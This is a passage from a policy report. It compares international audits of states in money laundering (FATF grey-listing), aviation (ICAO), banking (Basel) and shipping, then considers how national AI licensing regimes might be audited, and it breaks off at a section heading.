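A country that does badly enough in its evaluation goes to a review group. In the previous round, low ratings on six of the 11 outcomes were enough. The country then has a period to improve before the FATF decides whether to list it. Bosnia and Herzegovina's evaluation dates from December 2024 and Iraq's from November 2024, and both countries joined the grey list in June 2026, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). Both had made progress since their evaluations, but not enough to avoid being listed.

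The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions in June, and the FATF removed four in October. The 18 that remain are Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

The black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF wants other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but asks only for extra checks on business with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Myanmar was still on the grey list in early 2021, so a country can move from the grey list to the black list.

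To leave the grey list, a country has to complete an action plan agreed with the FATF. Kuwait's plan has three items, including more money laundering investigations into cash crossing the border, and Lebanon's has ten. Most plans require results, such as more prosecutions, as well as laws. When the FATF decides a country has substantially completed its plan, it sends a team to check that the reforms are under way and the government is still committed to them. The four countries removed in October 2026 had reached this stage in June.

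The time this takes varies a great deal:

| | Joined the grey list | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | Removed after two years |
| Monaco | June 2024 | Removed after two years and four months |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | Removed after three years |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | Removed after four years |
| Cameroon | June 2023 | Still listed, with all its deadlines expired |
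| Haiti | June 2021 | Still listed, with all its deadlines expired |

When Cameroon and Haiti missed their deadlines, the FATF only encouraged the two governments to continue their reforms. It acknowledges that Haiti is trying to reform during a social, economic and security crisis. Moving the country to the black list would hardly help. The FATF was less patient with Vietnam, which it warned in October about slow reform, according to The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026).

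National authorities decide how banks should respond to the lists. In the United States, FinCEN tells banks to consider the FATF's position when they review their policies. The European Union keeps its own list, a task that EU law gives to the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*. British law used to require extra checks on customers from countries on either FATF list. Since 30 June 2026 the automatic duty has covered only the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Firms must still make extra checks wherever they judge the risk to be high, and a country's place on the grey list may well affect that judgment.

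### What grey-listing costs

The FATF does not ask for extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries. But a bank that handles payments for a small foreign bank may earn little from it, and could face a large fine if some of the money turns out to be criminal. When the small bank's country joins the grey list, ending the relationship, which banks call "de-risking", may be cheaper than investigating it.

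The best-known estimate of the effect comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies, 42 of which the FATF had grey-listed at some point. They first tracked capital flows in the quarters around a listing, and found that inflows fell by more than 6% of GDP when a country was listed and then recovered fairly quickly.

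Other events could have caused that fall. Investors may have been leaving emerging markets in general, or the country may have been in a recession. Controlling for all of the dozens of such factors would make the estimate imprecise, so Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a machine-learning method that keeps the variables that help predict the outcome and drops the rest. With these controls, capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows, such as bank loans, each fell by about 3% to 4%.

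These percentages are of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, a fall of 7.6% means that inflows are $1.9 billion lower that quarter. Multiplying this by four would overstate the annual loss, because inflows recover quickly.

The estimate has other weaknesses. The FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions can put off investors even without a listing. Lasso can select only from the variables researchers have measured. Money also began to leave some countries a few quarters before their listing, so investors may have been reacting to the evaluation or to the problems behind it. Some of the missing inflows may have moved to informal channels, though Kida and Paetzold judge that most of the fall was real.

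*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, finds a smaller effect. Grey-listing reduces inflows by an estimated 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same imaginary country. The paper also compares flows just before and just after the FATF's announcements, a period too short for a country's institutions to change much. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP after the announcements.

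Part of the difference arises because Lagarda and Verastegui set out to measure only what the formal listing adds after banks and investors have already reacted to the evaluation. The total effect could therefore be larger, but their results suggest that the list itself accounts for much less than 7.6%. They also found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list. A bank can close a foreign bank's account in weeks, but may see little reason to bear the expense of reopening it.

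Some researchers find no effect from listing. A 2019 study by Morse estimated that listing reduced growth in cross-border bank lending by 15% to 16%, but only ten of the countries it covered had been on the list. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) added the other countries listed in the same period, and the effect was no longer significant. They found no effect on portfolio investment either. According to the EU Tax Observatory's summary, a study of 126 countries by Balakina and colleagues found no evidence that investors stigmatised listed countries.

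Together, the studies make it likely that many countries lose some inflows, but the loss is probably closer to the size that Lagarda and Verastegui found. The average hides differences between countries. In their results, the losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies that are open to trade and foreign capital. A country that already receives little foreign money has less to lose.

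### Harm to poor countries and charities

Grey-listing can hurt people who have nothing to do with money laundering. If foreign banks stop dealing with a country's banks, migrants may have to pay more to send money home and importers may struggle to pay suppliers. Kida and Paetzold cite evidence from the SWIFT payment network that countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments after a listing, while the number they sent did not change consistently. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research that links listing to lower development aid and multilateral lending, which a poor country may need in order to pay for the reforms the FATF wants.

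Charities have a similar problem. The FATF's standards require governments to protect non-profit organisations from abuse by terrorists, and some governments have used this requirement to justify restricting organisations they disliked. Banks may also refuse to transfer a charity's money to a war zone, where the people it helps need it most, because the checks cost more than the bank can earn from the transfer.

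In response, the FATF revised its Recommendation on non-profit organisations in 2023 to discourage blanket restrictions on them. In October 2024 it changed its criteria for reviewing countries to give priority to its own members, high-income countries and those with large financial sectors. It will normally review the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and will give them more time to improve. In June 2026 it wrote the United Nations' humanitarian exemption into its Recommendation on terrorist sanctions, so that sanctions do not block aid for basic needs.

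The change in the review criteria will probably help most, because it affects which countries the FATF lists. The FATF's appeals to banks are weaker. It says in its grey list statement that its standards do not call for cutting off whole classes of customers, and that countries should keep remittances and humanitarian money flowing. But it cannot make a bank keep an unprofitable customer, and a regulator is more likely to punish a bank for accepting criminal money than for turning away a charity.

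### A poor grade in banking

A poor grade from the Basel Committee has no comparable consequences. The Committee has no list that triggers checks on a country's banks, and no other government has to restrict them. Investors can instead study a bank's accounts, which are more recent than the Committee's report and more informative about that bank. A foreign supervisor could in principle demand more capital from the bank's local subsidiary, but its own country's banks probably want to do business in the other country and may fear retaliation.

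Members care about their reputations, and the pressure on them seems strongest before an assessment is published. Many jurisdictions amend their rules while the assessors are still working, as the United States partly did in 2014.

After its assessment was published, the European Union moved further from the standards in one of the areas the assessors had criticised. It already let banks hold less capital against loans to small and medium-sized businesses, and in 2019 it extended this discount to larger loans and added one for infrastructure projects. When it adopted the final Basel III rules in 2024, it kept the derivatives exemptions for which it had received the lowest possible grade ten years earlier. The United States kept the market risk rules that had failed its assessment, then missed the deadline for adopting the revised standard.

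### When outside pressure works

Outside pressure seems to work best when a foreign authority controls access to something that companies in the failing state want. The FAA can stop a foreign airline from opening a route to New York, and a port authority can detain a ship. Both can act under their own legal powers, without waiting for an international vote. The Basel Committee's members could restrict one another's banks, but have shown little interest in doing so.

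For a penalty to work, the companies that bear its cost also need some influence over their government. Airlines that lose routes will complain to the transport minister, and shipowners can move their ships, and the fees they pay, to another flag. The costs of grey-listing are spread more widely, and some fall on families who pay more to receive money from abroad and may never have heard of the FATF. But a finance minister who sees foreign investment fall will know about the FATF.

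The government must then be able to fix the problem. Thailand could afford to set up a new aviation authority and hire foreign experts. Haiti has been on the grey list for more than five years, and more pressure would not give it safer courts or more investigators. The reward for reform also has to come reasonably soon. A government has less reason to hurry if its country has permanently lost half its foreign banking relationships, or if its airlines must wait years for a second regulator to return.

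Size alone does not protect a state. The FAA put India in Category 2 in January 2014 and Mexico in May 2021, and both later returned to Category 1. South Africa, a member of the FATF and the G20, spent more than two and a half years on the grey list before it left in October 2025 along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025). These countries depended on American routes or foreign capital more than the United States or foreign investors depended on them.

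That is much less true of the largest economies. The United States passed nine of the 11 outcomes in its 2026 FATF evaluation, well short of the six low ratings that would have triggered a review in the previous round. Even after a much worse result, few foreign banks could afford to stop dealing in dollars. The EU's banks are similarly hard to avoid. The US and EU can also restrict other countries' airlines, but few countries could restrict theirs without losing valuable flights of their own.

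Russia has had an open SSC since 2022, but Western sanctions had already closed much of the world to its airlines, so the warning had little further effect on them. In June 2026 the FATF reaffirmed its suspension of Russia's membership, but Russia is on neither of its lists. Listing a large country requires broad agreement among the FATF's members, some of which still trade heavily with Russia.

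## Do the audits improve regulation and safety?

A state with a bad audit result may lose air routes or foreign investment, which gives it some reason to improve. But an audit makes people safer only if it leads the state to change its rules or practice, and if that change then reduces crashes, bank failures or crimes. There is fairly good evidence that audits change rules, at least in banking, but showing that they reduce harm is much harder.

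### Scores from one audit to the next

ICAO compared successive audits of the same states between 2014 and 2024. The effective implementation score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39 cases, by an average of 15.34. The mean change was therefore:

(50 × 20.76 − 39 × 15.34) ÷ 89 = +4.94 points

ICAO takes this as a sign that its programme has a positive effect on oversight. That is a generous reading, since 44% of the cases got worse. The mean also hides how far the scores moved:

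| Change from the previous audit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Fall of 15 points or more | 21 |
| Fall of 5 to 14 points | 11 |
| Less than 5 points either way | 16 |
| Rise of 5 to 14 points | 15 |
| Rise of 15 points or more | 26 |

(ICAO's chart labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to 89, so they are evidently numbers of cases.)

The median gain was less than five points. Four cases gained 50 points or more, and without them the mean gain would be under three points.

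In more than half of the cases, the score rose or fell by at least 15 points. Some of these changes must be real, because a government can rebuild its aviation authority or let it decay. But the score also depends on the edition of the questions, on the auditors, and on whether officials can find the right records during the audit. If these things can move a score by several points, a mean gain of five points is weak evidence of improvement.

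Scores can also rise without any improvement in oversight because of how ICAO chooses which states to re-audit. It takes account of poor earlier results, so it is likely to return to states whose last score was unusually low. For example, a state might average 60% if ICAO could audit it many times. One team visits while the head of licensing is away and half the files are missing, and gives it 50%. The next team finds the files and gives it 60%. The state appears to have gained ten percentage points, although its oversight is the same as before. This effect, called regression to the mean, produces apparent gains when auditors pick the worst performers and measure them again.

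States also influence the timing of audits. They can ask ICAO for a visit, and ICAO considers the progress they have documented when deciding whether to come. A government that has just finished reforms has good reason to ask, and one that expects a bad result may try to postpone.

Regional averages are better evidence of real improvement, because lucky and unlucky audits should mostly cancel out across a region. Between 2014 and 2024, a simple average of the eight critical elements rose from about 42% to 61% in Eastern and Southern Africa and from about 44% to 63% in Western and Central Africa, which have 24 states each. Chance is very unlikely to explain gains that large. But in North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the same average fell from 67% to 66%.

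These figures still don't show that the audits caused the African gains. Both regions may have improved because of foreign aid, growing airlines or generally better government. It is hard to test the audits' effect by comparing audited states with unaudited ones, because ICAO has audited nearly all its members. The few exceptions, such as Somalia and Tuvalu, would not make a sensible comparison for Kenya or Ghana.

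### Corrected banking rules

The Basel programme is the clearest evidence that audits change rules. By December 2016 it had assessed the capital rules of all its members and found more than 1,000 deviations, according to the Basel Committee (2016). Members corrected the large majority during the assessments.

The same thing happened with the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR), which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Basel Committee's *Review of all members' implementation of the LCR* (2017) counted more than 200 deviations. Members had already corrected the vast majority, and most of the rest were not material.

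It is easier to credit the assessments with these changes than to credit ICAO with a rise in a state's score, because the assessors pointed to a particular clause and the authorities rewrote it within months, before the cut-off date for the grade. Some authorities would no doubt have fixed their own drafting errors eventually, but probably not so many so quickly.

However, a count of deviations gives a missing definition the same weight as an exemption worth billions. The European Union and the United States corrected many small deviations but kept some of the large ones, so the assessments seem to work best on deviations that nobody strongly wants to keep.

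Much less is known about what happens after publication. Members report on their own follow-up, and the Basel Committee (2017) stated that it had not reviewed or evaluated the actions they described. It planned more of these reports for 2018, but its list of assessments, updated in December 2025, includes none later than March 2017. The list includes only one formal follow-up assessment of capital rules, for Japan in 2016. Japan had addressed some of the findings from 2012 and kept its top grade.

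### Laws that stay on paper

A government that wants a better audit result quickly will usually start by changing its laws. The FATF's figures fit this pattern, since technical compliance more than doubled in a decade while most countries still did badly on effectiveness.

ICAO's results for Western and Central Africa show something similar within one programme. Between 2014 and 2024, the average score for operating regulations rose from 55% to 78%, while the score for resolving safety issues rose only from 29% to 36%. A ministry can copy another country's regulations, but it needs its own inspectors to make an airline repair an aircraft.

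These governments did not necessarily pass laws only to please the auditors. A new law may need several years and a larger budget before it has much effect, and surveillance in the same region did improve, from 35% to 48%. The best way to tell whether a law needs more time or was passed for show is to return later and examine practice again. Austria already had nearly all the required laws in 2018, so lack of time is no longer a very good explanation for poor results there.

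Passing laws can do some good, because a law has to exist before anyone can enforce it. But an audit programme that reports mainly on whether countries have passed laws will overstate how much it has achieved.

### Fewer fatal accidents

Flying has become far safer since ICAO began its audits in 1999. ICAO plots the number of fatal accidents each year from 1975 to 2024 against a projection, which applies the lowest annual accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to each year's traffic. The actual number has fallen well below the projected one.

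To take a simplified example, if the best year before 1999 had one fatal accident per million flights, ICAO would project 20 fatal accidents for a year with 20 million flights and 40 for a year with 40 million. If only 10 happened in the busier year, the chart would show 30 fewer than projected.

Using the best early year is cautious in one respect, because an average year would have produced a higher projection. But the projection assumes that without further effort, safety would never have improved on that year. Manufacturers introduced more reliable engines and better systems for warning pilots that they are about to hit the ground, and airlines trained their crews in better simulators. These changes would have widened the gap on the chart even without ICAO's audits.

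ICAO accepts part of this point. It credits the decline to its programme "together with other contributing factors", including technology, and does not try to estimate the programme's share. The chart can't be used to estimate it either, because it combines all states and gives them the same starting date. A more useful chart would show whether accidents fell sooner in states that ICAO audited earlier, or fell most in states whose oversight improved most.

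### Audit scores and deaths

*International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) compared states to test whether those that comply better with ICAO's standards have fewer deaths in commercial aviation. It used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are usually small or zero but occasionally very large, such as a country's yearly deaths in air crashes. It found that compliance was associated with fatalities, and that fatality rates were also associated with a country's GDP and population.

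The article grew out of a master's thesis. *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, a result that was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety non-profit, ICAO had also reported a correlation between effective implementation and accident rates after its first full audit cycle.

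These results make it more plausible that good oversight saves lives, but they don't show that it does. A country with a competent government is likely to have better aviation inspectors, and also better weather services, hospitals and runway maintenance. Controlling for GDP removes only part of this effect, because some countries are much better governed than others of similar wealth. Even if good oversight reduces deaths, a correlation between scores and deaths does not show that the audits produced the good oversight.

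The airlines' trade association, IATA, cited deficient regulatory oversight as a contributing factor in 33% of accidents over the five years to 2017, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all flights took place under deficient oversight. If that share was also a third, weak oversight would not have raised the risk. If it was a tenth, flights under weak regulators had accidents more than four times as often as other flights.

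Accident records are incomplete even in aviation, which has a tradition of investigating every crash. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a database of accidents from many countries, cites an ICAO paper on 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023, of which only 57% had a published final report. Reports are missing partly because of the weak investigation authorities that ICAO's audits find. As a result, researchers know least about the causes of accidents in the places where oversight may matter most.

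Less serious incidents are a worse measure because they depend on people reporting them. The same work cites interviews in which pilots in Greece said that fear of blame and career damage discouraged reporting. A regulator that wins pilots' trust may therefore receive more reports even as flying becomes safer.

### Money laundering, banking and shipping

Researchers cannot even run this kind of regression for money laundering, because they have no reliable figure for the harm. Studies of grey-listing measure capital flows, not whether criminals find it harder to move money. FATF evaluations may have greatly reduced laundering or hardly affected it.

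Bank failures are easy to count, but they come in clusters, often years after the decisions that caused them. A country with weak rules can go a decade without a failure because house prices keep rising.

Shipping might offer the best chance to test whether audits work. In its second cycle, the IMO will audit some states about eight years before others, in an order based on the date of each state's last audit rather than the quality of its oversight. Foreign port inspectors will keep examining ships from all these states in the meantime. If audits help, detentions should fall faster among ships from the states audited early. Researchers would still have to check that the early and late groups were similar to begin with.

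### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US regulator, the FAA, had certified the design, and other countries relied on its judgment. The United States had long scored well above the world average in ICAO's audits.

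US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some certification work on its behalf by checking parts of a design, and Boeing's employees did much of this work on the MAX. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful than it had first planned.

The FAA then invited NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join it in examining the certification. Their Joint Authorities Technical Review, published in October 2019, found that the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The review also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA.

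*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, cites the crashes as evidence that relying too heavily on manufacturers to certify themselves is dangerous. It also notes that Congress responded in 2020 with a law that limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

ICAO's framework does cover delegation, since its surveillance element includes supervising people who carry out oversight on the authority's behalf. ICAO also warns that a state remains responsible for whatever it delegates, and still needs enough staff to deal with the delegate and process the information the delegate supplies. The FAA fell short on almost exactly this point.

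A state audit could still easily have missed the problem. The auditors would check that the FAA had procedures for supervising manufacturers' employees and look at a few examples. If the FAA had 2,000 design approvals on file and the auditors opened 20 at random, they would have a 1% chance of seeing any particular one. Even if they opened the right file, they would be checking whether the FAA had followed its procedures, and would be unlikely to work out what the software would do if a sensor failed.

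Every question also has the same weight, so failing one about the supervision of delegates would hardly lower the US score.

Auditors can be blamed for only part of this. A more thorough audit might have revealed that the FAA had too few specialists to supervise Boeing. But even a capable, well-staffed authority can make a bad engineering judgment, and an audit of its laws, staffing and procedures will not reliably catch that. To be sure about a particular aircraft, a foreign authority has to examine the design itself, which is expensive and gives up much of the benefit of relying on other states' certificates.

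### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was a large American bank that served technology companies. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. After it announced a loss on the sale of some of these bonds, customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March 2023. California's banking regulator closed the bank the next morning, according to Federal Reserve records.

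Five days later, on 15 March, came the cut-off date for the Basel Committee's assessment of US rules on the net stable funding ratio (NSFR), which requires banks to finance long-term assets with stable funding. The committee's *Assessment of Basel NSFR regulations* (2023) found the US rules largely compliant and gave the top grade to their scope, meaning which banks they covered.

The rules did not cover SVB. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faced stricter federal standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, sorted large banks into four categories. SVB's parent group was in the lowest, where banks were exempt from both the LCR and the NSFR unless they had at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding. The group reached that level only in December 2022, and would have had to meet reduced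 versions of the two ratios from the fourth quarter of 2023.

The assessors knew about the four categories but recorded them as an "observation", which does not affect the grade, because the Basel standard is mandatory only for internationally active banks. The United States did not class SVB as one. The assessors tested the effect of deviations on eight banks that held about 99% of the assets of internationally active US banks, and SVB was not among them. They did find a serious fault in the rules, which assumed that some government securities needed no stable funding, but this concerned the banks the rules covered.

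The assessors therefore seem to have applied the standard correctly. Their good grade for scope meant only that the rules covered the banks the Committee cared about, though a depositor could easily have taken it to mean more.

It is less clear that wider rules would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve calculated how SVB would have done:

| Test | Did it apply to SVB? | Result |
|---|---|---|
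| Full LCR | No | Failed: about 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, against a minimum of 100% |
| Reduced LCR | Not yet | Passed: about 103% in both months |
| Full NSFR | No | Passed |
| The bank's own liquidity stress test | Yes | Failed |

SVB would have needed about $8 billion more in high-quality liquid assets to meet the full LCR in December 2022, and about $14 billion more by February. The older rules would also have made it deduct losses on some of its bonds from its capital, reducing its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the minimum. The Federal Reserve adds that under stricter rules SVB might have managed itself differently, for instance by raising more capital or by staying below the thresholds to avoid the rules.

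The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* is more sceptical. It notes that neither ratio was necessarily designed to catch SVB's kind of problem, and that the LCR would have treated some of the bank's troublesome assets and liabilities fairly leniently. The LCR also assumes that withdrawals are spread over 30 days, whereas SVB's happened in one day. The full LCR would probably have given an earlier warning but might not have prevented the failure.

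The supervisors already had some warnings. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* reports that the Federal Reserve's review found its staff had not fully appreciated how vulnerable SVB was, and that when they did find weaknesses, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. States get their lowest ICAO scores for the same kind of failing. The Basel assessors could not have found this failing, because they do not assess supervision.

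The earlier grades were also less useful because of their timing. The Committee assessed the US version of the LCR in July 2017, before Congress and the Federal Reserve relaxed the rules for banks of SVB's size, and lists no second assessment. Das and Byres suggest using the programme to monitor such rollbacks. That would help with banks that the standard covers, but a government could still relax its rules for other banks without deviating from the standard.

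## What would an audit of national AI licensing regimes check?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for auditing how states control AI. It proposes an International AI Organization, modelled on ICAO, the IMO and the FATF, that would certify states instead of companies. The organization would work with national regulators to set minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators themselves. To certify a state, it would check that the state had written the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. It would probably also assess results, as the FATF does.

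### The International AI Organization

The proposal leaves out AI that a state develops for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues expect the serious risks to appear first in private companies and think governments will agree on civilian rules sooner than on military ones.

Normally only the home state's regulator would examine a company's models. An international inspector with that much access might learn how to build a leading model, and some governments would want that information.

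States could, however, ask the organization to monitor companies for them. This might suit a country that hosts a large data centre but has few AI specialists, because it would not have to set up its own technical agency. The country would still have to impose any penalties itself. When certifying such a country, the organization would partly be assessing its own monitoring, so it helps that the proposal gives certification and monitoring to separate branches.

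Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the organization should belong to the United Nations, because the most powerful states disagree more about AI than about aviation. It could instead be an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. They suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. A small group of states could start the scheme and admit others later.

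*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) compares several possible institutions. One would set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. It resembles the International AI Organization but is described in much less detail.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI, but the World Internet Conference mentions no plan for the organization to audit its members.

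### Three licences

Trager and colleagues would let each state choose how to carry out the standards, but they sketch a regime with three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who would need it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anyone who develops or releases a model that takes more than, for example, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train | Tell the regulator in advance about the data, training methods and hardware; have the risks evaluated; prevent unauthorised copying |
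| Company | Any company that uses more than a set amount of computing to train models | Show that its systems are secure; follow guidance on sharing models; document past compliance |
| Data centre | Any operator with more than, for example, 1,000 specialised chips | Account for every chip; protect models from attack; refuse to serve unlicensed companies and projects; report customers who train frontier models |

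During training, computers use large amounts of data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The number of operations is a convenient threshold because a regulator can estimate it before the model exists. But it is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. If better methods let developers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, a model that once needed 5 × 10²⁴ would need only 5 × 10²³ and no longer require a licence. Trager and colleagues therefore expect regulators to keep adjusting the threshold.

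The data centre licence gives the regulator a second source of information. A company might not report a large training run, but the operator that rents it the chips would have to.

The example thresholds leave a gap, though. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a centre with 900 chips would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁷ a second and reach 10²⁴ in about 32 days. The model would need a licence but the data centre would not, so the regulator would depend on the developer to report it. Developers could also split a training run among several centres. Trager and colleagues hope operators' reports would help regulators notice this, but small centres would not have to report. An auditor should therefore check both whether a state has thresholds and whether they work together.

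### Trade with uncertified states

The organization could not punish anyone, but certified states would refuse AI products if any part of the supply chain ran through an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified states. A country that wanted to sell AI services abroad, or to buy the chips to develop them, would therefore have a strong reason to seek certification. Outside pressure in aviation and shipping has also worked best when a foreign authority controls access to something companies want.

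For exports, Trager and colleagues point to the groups of states that already coordinate controls on missile technology and on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Members share information about sensitive sales and agree not to supply a buyer that another member has refused. Certification would be required for buying chips, but governments would still refuse some sales for other reasons.

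A stronger version of the scheme would make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Suppose Country A stops supervising its developers and loses its certificate. Country B would normally have to decide whether to restrict trade with A, and might prefer to let other countries bear the cost. Under the stronger version, B's law would already contain the restriction, which would take effect unless B blocked it, and blocking it would put B's own certificate at risk.

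Trager and colleagues present this condition as an option, because it would take more political will to launch than a weaker version that only asks states to put the restrictions into their trade laws. If a country with a very large market left, the others would lose much of their reason to comply, and the scheme might revert to the weaker version or collapse.

### What auditors would find in December 2026

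The proposal assumed that leading states would soon adopt licensing or something close to it. Most have not:

| Jurisdiction | Rules for frontier AI | Type |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Developers may give the government early access to their models | Voluntary in law |
| California | Developers must disclose safety information and report incidents (since January 2026) | Disclosure |
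| New York | Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Registration and disclosure |
| Illinois | A law similar to California's takes effect in 2027 | Disclosure |
| European Union | Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025 | Duties without a licence |
| China | Separate rules cover generative AI services, labelling of AI content and AI agents | Registration, which critics call licensing |
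| South Korea | The AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026 | General AI law |
| Japan | A law promotes AI, and the government issues guidelines for businesses | Mainly guidance |

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three US state laws rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes so fast. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's choices may matter well beyond the state.

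New York's law has the most specific duties. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor could check much of this from dated records. But registration identifies developers without requiring the state to decide whether their models are safe enough to release.

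China may be closer to licensing. An opinion piece from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns the United States against pre-release vetting and argues that China's registration process has become a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over AI products. If the piece is right, China can block a release, but the veto also covers what AI products may say. An audit of safety licensing would have to establish whether officials were testing for dangerous capabilities or forbidden opinions.

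### The United States between voluntary and mandatory

The US federal position is the hardest to classify. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June, told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process that assesses their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

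Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the controls to national security concerns and a disagreement over whether users could get around a model's safeguards. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the government had reportedly cleared a broad release.

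The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing because other developers have now seen what can happen to a company that does not cooperate. The think tank is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but the description seems fair for those two companies. But no statute requires a permit for a release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the administration would need existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress to impose a permit system lawfully.

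The government finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026; Conner also wrote the Center's analysis). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish it. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models, which anyone can download, after their release.

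International auditors would have trouble giving credit for such a framework. In 2014 the Basel assessors gave the United States no credit for requirements in unpublished work programmes, because outsiders could not see them. AI auditors who followed the same rule would disregard the framework.

Congress may yet create a regulator that is easier to audit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, none of them yet law, that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will examine companies, but an audit of a regulator could later use their reports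 to help check whether it had missed something.

### The missing standard

No shared standard for licensing frontier AI is precise enough to audit against. International work has mostly produced broad principles, company commitments or methods. Frontier developers have made joint commitments on safety assessments and risk thresholds, but these do not bind governments. A network of national AI institutes published points of agreement on automated testing in February 2026. These may help regulators run better tests, but they do not specify which models a regulator must test or what result should prevent a release.

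Companies can also be certified under international standards for managing their use of AI. A state could require this certification and still have no way to stop a dangerous model.

A usable standard would have to specify at least which models need a licence, which tests they must undergo, what results should lead to refusal and how well developers must protect the weights. A rule that required only "adequate" security would have the same problem as shipping rules that leave everything to the satisfaction of the flag state.

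Regulators would have to keep some details of their tests secret, since a published test for bioweapons knowledge could help a developer train its model to pass, or help a criminal. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. This seems workable for an audit of states too. Auditors could compare each country's threshold with the shared one, and a few with security clearance could examine the tests.

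### Grading 24 countries from public documents

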